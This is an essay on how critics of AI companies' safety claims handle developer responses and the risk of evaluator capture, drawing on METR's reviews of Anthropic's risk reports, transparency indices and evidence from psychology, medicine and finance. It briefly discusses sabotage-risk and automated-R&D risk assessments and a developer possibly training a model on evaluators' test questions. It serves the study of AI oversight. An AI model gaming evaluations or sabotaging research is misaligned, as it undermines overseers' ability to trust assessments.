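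The Midas Project makes accusations instead of giving grades. In June 2025, it and another campaign group, the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, a collection of concerns about OpenAI's leadership, governance and safety culture. Much of it came from earlier journalism. Since the original reporters had often asked OpenAI to comment, anyone compiling such a collection should include the company's answers with the charges. Eight months later, the Midas Project made the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan's article does not mention any contact between the group and OpenAI beforehand, and the answer most readers saw was the one Fortune obtained.

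Individual forum writers make similar accusations. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued on LessWrong that Anthropic was probably not meeting the security commitments in its safety policy. He read the policy as promising to protect the company's models from corporate spies, including those at the firms whose data centres run them, and he doubted that Anthropic could keep such firms out. Part of the dispute was about the policy's wording, which anyone could debate. The rest depended on security arrangements that Anthropic keeps secret for good reasons, so the company might have been able to say that he was wrong but not show why.

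| Critic | Contact before publication | Time to answer | Where the answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 index | Survey; the published method mentions no draft grades | At most 44 days | Reviewers' evidence sheets and an appendix |
| SaferAI's ratings, by Stelling and colleagues | None mentioned in the scoring process | None stated | None stated |
| AI Lab Watch | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
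| Midas Project, OpenAI Files | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Midas Project, SB 53 allegation | None mentioned by Nolan | None stated | Fortune's article |
| Habryka's LessWrong post | Unclear | Unclear | Comments are open to company staff |

Some critics whose entries are unclear may have emailed the company, heard nothing and not thought it worth mentioning. But readers of a serious accusation would like to know whether the company was contacted, and a critic can tell them in one sentence, such as "We sent OpenAI these three questions on Monday and had no reply by Friday."

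### An earlier audit that warned the companies

Researchers were giving AI companies notice before most of these groups began rating them. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each product got at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong, but the error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Megvii and 34.7% for IBM.

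The researchers sent the companies their results before making them public in February 2018. This resembled a custom in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer first. IBM had time to run its own tests and prepare a new version of its product, so news reports could include its response alongside the criticism.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Megvii and 17.0% for IBM. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

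The companies that had been named and warned did much better, but it is unclear from the comparison how much the warning contributed. All three received private notice and bad publicity, and the publicity may have caused most of the improvement. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so they might have been improving as well. The results are some evidence against the fear that notice lets a company bury a finding, since all three products improved and the audit still became famous.

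Buolamwini had written to Amazon in 2018, but after the follow-up came out, the company still objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version and the wrong feature of its product. Before running a test, a critic can reduce the risk of such a dispute by asking the company which version it considers current.

IBM's prompt answer also needed checking. When the first audit appeared, the company reported that its new version made mistakes on 3.5% of darker-skinned women in its own tests. Six months later, Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17.0% on the original photographs, nearly five times as high.

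## How much a developer's response improves accuracy

A developer's response can improve accuracy in three ways. The critic may learn of a mistake in the criticism and fix it before publishing. The developer may check its records to prepare an answer and find that its safety claim was wrong. If neither side changes its mind, readers can still see both accounts at once and compare them.

In the best-documented exchanges with an AI company, the company seems to have corrected its own claims more often than the critic withdrew a false charge, although people who argue for advance notice usually have the critic's mistakes in mind. A press statement is enough to show readers the company's side, but it will rarely reveal that the company's claim is wrong. To find such errors, the critic has to ask specific questions and someone at the company has to look up the answers.

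### The missing survey answer

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research as very low. The model had become too capable for most of the company's tests of this ability to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model had a more than 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. The company reported that none of them believed it did.

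METR spent nine weeks on this part of the report. It received supporting documents on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, and published on 8 May.

Outsiders could already find one weakness in the survey. The model's system card disclosed that three of the 16 respondents had at first called such a replacement likely and two had called it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In a March review, METR had used the system card to argue that the company's summary overstated the result.

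METR found the other weakness only through private correspondence. One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic wrote that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be right, but it doesn't mean the person answered no. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

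The one missing answer out of 16 mattered because the survey was Anthropic's main evidence, and the answer belonged to one of the five people whose first answers had been the most worrying.

Anthropic also let METR see the questionnaire. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 1%, so even 16 clear answers could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a higher danger level in or out, and METR thought this might nudge them towards ruling it out.

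Some of what Anthropic sent supported its own case. In March, METR had been very uncertain whether the follow-up messages had pressured staff to change their answers. By May, it had read summaries of those conversations and had no reason to expect strong pressure. It had also seen examples of the model's mistakes and other internal results that made a low risk more plausible. METR agreed that the risk was very low partly because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

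The main gain was a correction to the developer's claim. METR also softened one of its own suspicions and made a sharper criticism than it could have from public documents. Someone writing about the survey without contacting Anthropic could have complained that five people changed their minds, but would not have known that one of the five never gave an answer.

### Why METR published two reviews

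If a developer fixes its claim after seeing a draft, the critic must either keep a complaint about a sentence that no longer exists or delete it and leave readers unaware that the developer got something wrong.

METR avoided the choice by publishing both its original review and the updated one. In the original summary, METR described a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, because the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. In the updated summary, METR wrote that it had no issues with the presentation. Anyone who read only the updated review would have thought Anthropic had described its survey correctly from the start.

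METR also removed a smaller complaint, that Anthropic's report had left out the word "modest". The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, so the omission made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

METR's advice to use the original review is sensible, because people read such reviews partly to judge how far to trust the company's next report, which may not get an outside reviewer. A company that fixes a mistake when asked deserves more trust than one that refuses, but less than one that got it right the first time. The updated review also relied on changes METR had not yet seen in published form. METR promised a further review if anything in the published version materially affected its opinion.

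A critic who works alone can avoid writing everything twice by quoting the original claim with its date, then adding that the developer corrected it on a later date, after the critic asked about it.

### What happened to METR's lists of issues

METR sorts its disagreements by severity. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about one of the developer's claims without overturning the main conclusion, and a minor issue is very unlikely to affect that conclusion. METR has published before-and-after information for three reviews of Anthropic. The October 2025 figures are METR's own, and the other figures come from counting the issues it listed.

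| Review | Before | After | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor | Anthropic revised its report and answered questions, and METR added some new issues |
| March 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | Anthropic revised its report |
| May 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | METR assumed that Anthropic would make two revisions |

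The October list shrank by 11 issues, but that is not a count of METR's errors. METR explained that some issues on the final list were not in earlier versions, so more than 11 of the old ones must have been removed. It also wrote that Anthropic's published report addressed many of the issues it had raised, which suggests that Anthropic often changed its text because the criticism was fair. Anthropic dealt with other issues in conversation or in writing. In those cases METR may have misunderstood something, or Anthropic may have supplied evidence that it should have included in the first place. METR published only the final list, so outsiders can't tell which of the removed issues were METR's mistakes.

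METR described one October correction in detail, and the mistake was Anthropic's. The company had said in a checklist answer that a certain kind of training pressure on the model's written reasoning was negligible, and it later had to revisit that answer.

By March 2026, METR had a better system. Anthropic sent it a draft risk report on 11 February and answered questions on more than two dozen points. Anthropic received METR's draft review on 25 February and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR (2026) published a review of each version and again recommended its review of the original draft.

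METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February draft, shows how private answers from Anthropic changed METR's criticisms before METR finished writing. METR dropped three minor issues and downgraded a fourth from significant to minor, but it left all four in the text and told readers that private correspondence had changed its mind. In one case, METR had wanted to know why the model refused certain research tasks less often than earlier models, and Anthropic explained the cause. In another, METR had complained that the report left out a test score because Anthropic considered the test unreliable, and Anthropic confirmed that the score was low.

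These are the clearest examples in METR's reviews of a developer's response changing the criticism itself. In both, METR had correctly noticed that the report lacked some information, and Anthropic then supplied it, so the response didn't really correct a mistake by METR. METR's labels partly solve dynomight's problem of doubts that disappear after a private answer, because readers can see that METR had a doubt and that Anthropic settled it, though not always what the answer was.

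METR's review changed more after Anthropic revised its report. The updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) no longer includes two significant issues and six minor ones. It also omits one of the three privately resolved issues, because Anthropic had added the missing fact to its report. METR changed its rating of the reasoning behind one of Anthropic's four main claims from having significant issues to sufficient. But METR's two main objections remained, and it reached the same overall conclusion in both reviews, that the risk was very low but not negligible.

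Not every answer reassured METR. Anthropic told it that one experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse on it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic deserves credit for mentioning this, since METR might never have found out.

All three exchanges took place under favourable conditions. METR had access to internal material under a nondisclosure agreement, and it agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion each time, so the two mostly discussed how well Anthropic had argued for it. Nobody was accusing the company of breaking a law or lying. METR's report on four companies changed less. After the companies commented on a courtesy draft, METR made minor edits for accuracy.

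### Companies contesting their transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives figures for a larger group of companies. Its researchers award developers up to 100 points, one for each item of information they disclose, such as the energy used to train a model. The researchers let companies respond to their initial scores in all three editions, but under different rules.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten companies based on public documents. The researchers sent each company its scores with the sources and reasons, and gave it two weeks to contest them. Companies could cite only public information, so any changed score corrected something the researchers had missed or misread. The researchers also invited the companies to publish written responses.

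The 2024 edition mixed corrections with new disclosures. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 developers to report on themselves, and 14 agreed. The researchers returned the scored reports and discussed the scores with the developers for several weeks by email and video call. The average score was 58, up from 37 the year before. Over the whole process, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. AI21 Labs and Writer published the carbon emissions from building their models for the first time.

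Those 14.2 points measure new disclosures by companies, not mistakes by the researchers. A company that had never published its emissions deserved no point for them until it did. The new information was mostly of kinds that companies could release fairly safely. Companies' scores for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%, and Bommasani and colleagues attribute the low scores to the legal risks of revealing what is in the data. The gains were also very uneven. AI21 Labs gained 50 points between editions and OpenAI gained one.

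Readers could also see some of the remaining disagreements, because the published reports mark where a company disclosed something useful but the researchers decided it was not enough to earn a point.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave companies one week to respond. On average, a company's response led to updates on 18.9 items and raised its score by 9.71 points, and the largest rise was 19 points. Companies can evidently make substantial corrections or additions on a short deadline. But a score could rise because the researchers had overlooked a document or because the company had just released one, so the 9.71-point average is not an error rate. It also can't be compared with the 2024 figure of 14.2 points, because that figure covers the companies' initial reports as well as their objections, and the researchers replaced the list of items in 2025.

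Companies also have little reason to point out mistakes in their favour. Suppose the researchers wrongly deny a company five points and wrongly award it five others, so the total happens to be correct. If the company contests only the five points it lost and the researchers restore them, the final score is five points too high, even though every change was correct.

Developer responses could bias the scores, because many scores are close calls and a company can contest only the ones that went against it. In both 2023 and 2024, two researchers scored every item separately and initially disagreed on about 15% of them. To reduce this bias, raters could recheck a random sample of the points a company did not contest. The bias is less of a problem for a watchdog group with a list of allegations, since it usually isn't giving the company credit for anything. But a critic who praises one safeguard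 and criticizes another should ask the developer to confirm both.

### An objection that readers could weigh

In November 2026, the American public radio network NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in three from Anthropic's Claude, one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

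Anthropic objected that part of the test used the interface for software developers rather than the website an ordinary voter would use, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

None of this changed the published error rates, but it helped readers. Someone who saw only the figure for Claude might not have wondered how the testers reached the chatbot, and someone who saw only Anthropic's objection might have dismissed the whole test. Seeing the objection and the testers' answer together, a reader could tell that Anthropic had raised a reasonable point and that the testers had checked it. GAO's readers can make the same comparison with agencies' letters.

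The word "comparable" is vague, and the testers could have settled the matter by publishing the error rate for each interface and the number of questions behind it. Anthropic's reply that safeguards "may" have been inactive was also vaguer than necessary, because the company can find out which safeguards run on its own interface. A critic who gets an answer like this should ask a follow-up question before publishing.

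Microsoft's response may describe a real improvement. If so, that improvement helped voters more than anything Anthropic said. But Microsoft's claim needs to be checked with a new test, as did IBM's claim that it had improved its face-analysis software.

### Evidence from replication in psychology

When researchers repeat a published study and fail to get the same result, the original team often objects that they did it wrong. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether such objections are usually right. If they are, critics should consult the people whose work they are checking before they start.

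Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, proposed in *A New Etiquette for Replication* (2014) that researchers send a detailed plan to a study's original authors before trying to replicate it. He argued that the methods section of a psychology paper rarely includes every detail that matters, because small differences can affect how people behave. The original authors would have a limited time to comment, and the researchers could reject any suggestion but would have to explain why. The journal's reviewers would see the correspondence.

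Other psychologists objected that a published method should be complete enough for strangers to follow, and that the original authors are at fault if it isn't. They also worried that consultation would let authors delay an unwelcome study, or give them an excuse to dismiss it if the researchers ignored any of their advice. An effect that appears only when its discoverer helps set up the experiment may not be worth much. A similar objection applies to some safety claims. If a developer says its safeguards protect ordinary users, those safeguards should work in a test the developer did not help design.

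In *Many Labs 4*, Klein and colleagues (2022) tested whether advice from a study's original authors helps other researchers reproduce its finding. They chose the well-known finding that people who have just thought about their own death defend their country more strongly against criticism. Some laboratories followed a procedure prepared with the original authors' advice, while others designed their own from the published paper. Across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, neither approach reproduced the finding. The researchers could not tell whether the advice helped, because there was no effect for a better procedure to detect.

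The study did provide an accidental example of a useful response. After an early version appeared in 2019, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (2020) objected that the study had departed from its published plan by including laboratories with too few participants. Pyszczynski had co-authored the original finding and had an obvious interest in the result, but the objection was fair. The final paper used a smaller set of laboratories and still found no effect.

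A more informative study, *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole et al., 2020), revisited ten earlier replications whose designs had worried the original authors before data collection. Only one of the ten had produced a statistically significant result. The researchers revised the procedures, had experts review them, and ran the old and new versions side by side in several laboratories, typically with more than 1,200 participants per study.

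The revisions made almost no difference. The researchers measured each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median was 0.05 with the revised procedures and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Most of the effects were very small with either set of procedures, even though the original authors' concerns had sounded plausible.

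This is a reason not to accept a developer's objection merely because the developer is the expert, but it doesn't show that consulting developers is useless. Ebersole and colleagues studied disputed findings that had mostly failed to replicate already, and better procedures can't reveal an effect that isn't there. Also, while the original author of a psychology study can usually only guess which detail mattered, a developer can often say exactly which version of a model a critic tested and which safeguards were on. Either fact might change the result completely.

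It is better to test a developer's objection than to argue about it. Ebersole and colleagues ran both of the disputed procedures, and the testers of the election chatbots did something similar when they tried the web interface. Critics who study a public model can often run such a test in an afternoon.

Sharing a draft can also be routine for researchers who criticise published work. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson write Data Colada, a blog that examines the statistics and data behind other people's research. Their policy is to send a draft to the authors whose work they discuss, ask what they should change, and link to any response when they publish. This gives them a chance to correct their own mistakes and lets readers see the other side. Their archive shows that critics can follow such a policy for years and still publish severe findings. It doesn't show how many errors the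 policy prevented, because readers see only the finished posts.

### What remains unmeasured

There seems to be no published count of how often a developer's response showed that an accusation about its AI safety claims was false. METR's labels come closest, but they cover one evaluator and one company that mostly agreed with each other. ProPublica doesn't say how many stories it has changed because of replies. Watchdog groups and forum writers, who probably have the most to gain from checking with developers, rarely keep a public record of what they changed as a result.

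A count of the errors caught by giving notice would also need to be compared with the number that would have come out anyway, as the coding error in the revised Open Philanthropy model did. Giving notice can prevent the harm an error would do between publication and correction, and the harm from errors that nobody would otherwise have caught. That benefit might be small for a popular post about a released model, but it could be large for an accusation about a company's internal tests, which no reader could check.

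A changed sentence also doesn't prove that the change was right. A critic who drops a false allegation would look the same in the statistics as one who is talked out of a true one. To distinguish them, someone would have to learn the truth later, perhaps from a lawsuit or leaked documents, and compare it with both the draft and the published version. Critics could make this comparison possible by keeping their drafts and the developer's replies.

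It is also unclear how much readers gain from seeing a response. They may skip it, or give a confident denial more weight than it deserves. Researchers could test this with old disputes whose facts are now known, by giving people the same article with and without the company's statement and asking what they think happened.

Raters are in the best position to measure how many errors a factual check removes. A rater could send companies a randomly chosen half of its draft factual findings, then have an independent checker examine all the findings without knowing which ones the companies had seen. The difference in error rates between the two halves would show how much the companies' replies had improved accuracy. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covered 333 combinations of company and indicator, probably enough to detect a large difference.

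## How review by the developer can weaken the findings

METR and Anthropic both improved their documents by exchanging drafts. But readers can't tell from a published review whether the reviewer dropped a doubt because it was mistaken or because arguing about it had become tiresome.

Capture happens when a critic comes to serve the interests of the body it criticises, and it doesn't require a bribe. For example, an evaluator who has just reviewed one of a developer's models might hope to review the next. Only the developer can give her access, so she writes with its likely objections in mind and leaves out a suspicion that she could prove only with documents she hasn't seen. The company's staff then comment on her draft, and over a few calls "the tests were inadequate" becomes "the tests had limitations". After several reviews she knows the company's researchers well and has come to regard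 the problems they work on as the important ones.

None of these decisions looks wrong by itself. Reviewers should drop claims they can't support, and someone who understands a company better may have good reasons to judge it less harshly. Some of these decisions are much easier for readers to detect than others.

| Step | What a reader might detect | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The critic needs future access | Contract terms, free use of models, repeated work for one company | How much the critic fears losing them |
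| The critic anticipates objections | Almost nothing | Sentences the critic never wrote |
| The critic drops claims that are hard to defend | An admission by the critic, or an early draft | Which claims, and whether favourable ones met the same standard |
| The critic softens wording in negotiation | Differences between the draft and the final text | Changes agreed before anyone saved a draft |
| The critic comes to share the developer's view of what matters | The questions asked over several reports, compared with other critics' questions | Whether evidence or familiarity changed the critic's mind |

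### What METR admitted about its Frontier Risk Report

METR described several of these pressures on its own pilot in its Frontier Risk Report of 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

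The four received the courtesy draft a week before publication but could not approve or block that report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, though it also wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers who see four companies named therefore can't tell whether a fifth took part and left because it disliked how the process was going. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. METR let the companies remove a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and it didn't tell readers where.

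METR explained that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, which affected its decision to offer the silent exit. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR said it still stood by its claims and conclusions.

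METR left out unflattering claims that it described as weak and marginal. A reader who commented on its summary thought it had done so to preserve relationships, and wrote that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That goes a little further than METR's own explanation, and an editor might have cut the claims too. But METR's note mentions only unflattering claims, so we can't tell whether it would have cut an equally weak claim that made a company look good. If it applied a stricter standard to criticism than to praise, the report would flatter the companies even though every sentence in it was true.

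Readers probably lost more from the decision to avoid comparisons. Someone in government who wants to know which company monitors its AI agents worst can't learn that from an average over four companies. The Future of Life Institute publishes rankings of companies, but it doesn't have METR's access to their records. METR presumably thought that companies would be less willing to open those records for a ranking, and it may have been right.

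METR deserves credit for publishing all this, since otherwise nobody outside would know about the claims it left out. It could easily have also published, without naming companies, how many unflattering claims it dropped and how many redactions it accepted without argument.

### Whether evaluators should publish their evidence

Four months later, Cotra argued that readers should have to rely less on evaluators' judgement. She wants outside investigators to focus on producing new evidence about risk instead of verifying companies' claims, and to publish as much of that evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could form their own view of the hard scientific questions.

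She expects three benefits. AI companies could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is socially and legally difficult for competitors to do in private. Scientists outside the companies, who have much less to gain from fast development than the companies' employees do, could help set standards. Outsiders could also evaluate the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

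Of these, the effect on which questions an evaluator investigates is the most relevant to capture by the developer. If an evaluator publishes its data and writes "the tests had limitations", a reader can look at the data and decide that the tests were hopeless. A reader may even rediscover a criticism that the evaluator dropped. Publishing evidence helps less with the choice of questions, because an investigation that nobody carried out leaves no data.

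Critics of this position can reply that evaluators would see less without confidentiality. *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* (2025) made the general case eighteen months before Cotra wrote. It argues that both sides need privacy, and that existing arrangements protect evaluators' privacy especially badly. For example, an evaluator may want to keep its test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train a model to answer them.

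METR's pilot supports the reply. Four competing developers let METR read the raw reasoning of their best internal models, and it is hard to believe that they would have done so if METR had planned to publish all of it. Nobody has measured how much access evaluators would lose under stricter publication rules, so any estimate is a guess. Cotra accepts part of the point, conceding that evaluators have limited time and must allow for redactions of intellectual property. She notes that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face came with an appendix on its methods but without its prompts or code.

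The need for confidentiality justifies hiding some evidence, but it is a poor reason to hide how the evaluator and the company negotiated. Letting a company leave silently protects its reputation more than its trade secrets, since METR could announce the company's exit without revealing anything METR saw there. The best argument for allowing silent exits is that it helped persuade companies to join a first attempt with no established template, and that argument weakens each time METR repeats the exercise. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

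*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes a compromise in which each company would publish a policy limiting redactions to possibly very dangerous information and key intellectual property that has little bearing on risk. The company would flag any redaction that hid something important for judging risk. Publicly named outsiders without conflicts of interest would check whether the company had followed its policy and say whether the redactions removed key evidence. If Anthropic had published such a policy beforehand, readers could have compared its heavy redactions of November 2026 with that policy.

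### How often pressure changes a report

There seem to be no measurements of capture among evaluators of AI companies. Other fields have some, including evidence related to the fear of losing access. Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, studied stock analysts, who recommend buying or selling a company's shares and forecast its earnings. They reasoned that if managers reward friendly analysts with information, those analysts' forecasts should become more accurate relative to other analysts' after a favourable recommendation, and they found that this happened. The sample contained roughly 20,000 recommendations from 1993 to 2002, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006).

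The researchers inferred the flow of information from the forecasts rather than observing it. Innovations Report's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* noted that the evidence was strongest for the years before Regulation FD, a federal securities rule that restricted companies from telling favoured analysts important facts before telling the public. An AI developer faces no such restriction when it decides which evaluators to give access to.

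Professional evaluators of public programmes often face requests to change their reports. Morris and Clark (2013), in *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, sent an anonymous survey to a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, and 37% replied. Of those, 42% had felt pressure to misrepresent findings, usually to make them look better than the evaluator thought they were. Respondents believed that the pressure had led to misrepresentation in 16% of the episodes. The 42% figure could be too high, because people who had faced pressure may have been more likely to answer, and the 16% figure could be too low, because evaluators may be reluctant to admit that they gave in.

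The requests ranged from more positive wording to a false interpretation of the results, according to Social Science Space's (2016) account of surveys in several countries. Many of the people making them may have seen nothing wrong with them. In just under 40% of episodes in Morris and Clark's survey, the evaluators thought the other side knew it was asking for misrepresentation. Likewise, an engineer who built a safety test may sincerely think a harsh description of it is unfair.

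Comments from an interested party can still be useful. Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2022), in *Don’t you forget about me*, distinguish constructive influence, such as correcting factual errors, from influence that distorts the interpretation. They surveyed people in the United States who commission evaluations and found that those dissatisfied with an evaluation made more attempts at potentially destructive influence. The survey received only 62 usable responses from more than 55,000 emails, so this is weak evidence at best. But it fits the common-sense expectation that a developer will push hardest to change the reviews that matter most.

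*Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group and Page, 2014) surveyed 205 academics who had recently completed research for the British government. According to LSE's (2013) summary, 52% said officials had asked for significant changes to their drafts, meaning changes to the interpretation of findings or the weight given to them. Times Higher Education's *Government-commissioned researchers 'leaned on'* gives a milder breakdown, in which 33% had received requests for "one or two" changes and 19% for more substantial ones.

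Yet this pressure had no measurable effect on whether the final report supported government policy. Only officials' involvement in devising the research questions made a difference. When academics devised the questions themselves, 23% of their reports were broadly supportive, and the share was substantially higher when officials helped.

"Broadly supportive" is a crude measure, because a report can lose its most critical paragraph without changing category. A survey of 205 people could also miss a modest effect. Still, the finding suggests that early conversations about what the evaluator will examine deserve at least as much concern as a developer's comments on a draft. A developer that steers an evaluator towards its strongest safeguards has less need to dispute the report's wording later.

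### Sponsors who control the publication of drug trials

Clinical trials provide the best data on what happens when an interested company has power over publication. In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) examined 647 protocols (trial plans) for trials with industry involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 86% gave the company the right to disapprove or at least review the researchers' manuscripts. The wording was often so ambiguous that Kasenda and colleagues couldn't reliably distinguish a veto from a right to comment.

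Readers of the medical journals rarely learned about this. Of the articles on 268 published trials whose agreements the researchers could see, 73.5% did not mention the agreement. Twenty-five articles suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained restrictions. Readers of an AI evaluation should therefore want to see the contract's publication terms, not just a statement that the evaluator was independent.

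More recent Danish trials looked similar. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom-of-information requests to get the documents for 42 trials that ethics committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. The company could constrain publication in 71% of the trials and delay it in half, and in 31% the researchers had to comply with its comments. None of the patient consent forms mentioned the constraints. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they couldn't share their own detailed data.

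Neither study shows that these rights changed any results, because a company that has them may never use them. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, came closer to measuring an effect. She collected trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that compared the same drugs but had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

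Across her sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial (0.17 standard deviations, on a base of 0.35). Observable differences in trial design, such as dosage and the patients' ages, explained little of this gap, though that estimate was very imprecise. The main cause seems to have been that sponsors' trials were less likely to be published when the results were disappointing. Adding the unpublished trials she could find removed about a fifth of the gap. If researchers had run four trials for each one in her sample, and the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones she found, publication bias would explain about 90% of the gap.

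The comparison with AI is loose. A drug company commonly pays for the trial and owns the data, and it can often keep a whole trial unpublished. METR doesn't take the companies' money, and none of the four could block its pilot report. A critic who uses public documents gives the developer no power over publication. The 49% therefore can't be used to estimate how much a developer's comments make its models look better. Oostrom also measured numerical results, which would not change if someone softened the discussion section.

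Her finding is most relevant to vetoes and silent exits, because both can keep an unwelcome result from being published. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and the effect of sponsorship shrank afterwards. Other norms were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline. A similar remedy may work for evaluators, who could announce at the start which companies had joined, what they would examine and when they would publish. Readers would then notice if a company was missing from the final report.

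Government funders also put pressure on researchers. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, surveyed researchers who had published trials on health behaviour, such as smoking and diet, and half of those eligible replied. Of the 98 who answered the relevant questions, 18% reported at least one attempt by a funder to suppress findings, and six people had been asked to alter their conclusions. Government-funded researchers reported many of these attempts and industry-funded researchers reported none, though the numbers are far too small to show that industry behaves better. A government evaluator of AI would need publication rules as much as a private one would.

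### Two rules from finance

Financial regulators have had to decide how a company can correct an analyst's facts without negotiating the analyst's conclusions. FINRA regulates brokerage firms in the United States, and its rule *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* requires them to bar the companies they write about from reviewing a report before publication, except to verify facts.

The analyst may send the company sections of the draft, but not the summary, the rating (such as "buy" or "sell") or the price target. Before sending anything, the analyst must give the complete draft to the firm's legal or compliance staff. The analyst can still change the rating or target after hearing from the company, but must justify the change in writing and get written authorisation from those staff, who have already seen the original. The firm keeps the drafts and the final version for three years.

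Two other parts of the rule would be useful to AI evaluators. A brokerage firm that stops covering a company must tell its customers and publish a final report or, if that isn't feasible, explain why it stopped. Firms must also publish the percentage of their ratings that are "buy", "hold" and "sell". An evaluator could likewise publish a running count of how often it has agreed with developers' main safety claims. A high count wouldn't prove capture, since the claims might be true, but it would give readers something to ask about.

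The rule forbids a firm's own employees to retaliate against an analyst for an unfavourable report, but it doesn't stop the company covered in the report from becoming less helpful to the analyst, as Chen and Matsumoto's results suggest companies did.

The European rule concerns credit ratings, which grade how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. The agency must notify the rated entity before publishing a rating. ESMA's *Disclosure and Presentation of Credit Ratings* (2023), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, says the entity must have at least 24 hours, starting during its working hours, to report factual errors. If the entity confirms sooner that it has found none, the agency can publish at once.

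In Europe, the company can respond to the verdict itself, but it may have only a day to do so. The American rule protects the verdict by withholding it from the company. A critic of a safety claim could combine the two rules, but should give the company longer than the European rule does when the facts are harder to check.

### A procedure and a change log for critics

Adapted to a critique of a safety claim, the two rules give a procedure that even a critic working alone could follow:

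1. Write the complete draft, including the conclusion and how confident you are in it, before sending the developer any of it. Give a dated copy to someone who has no dealings with the company.
2. Send the developer the factual passages, such as what the safety claim was, which model version you tested and what happened. Keep back the summary, the headline, any grade and the overall conclusion.
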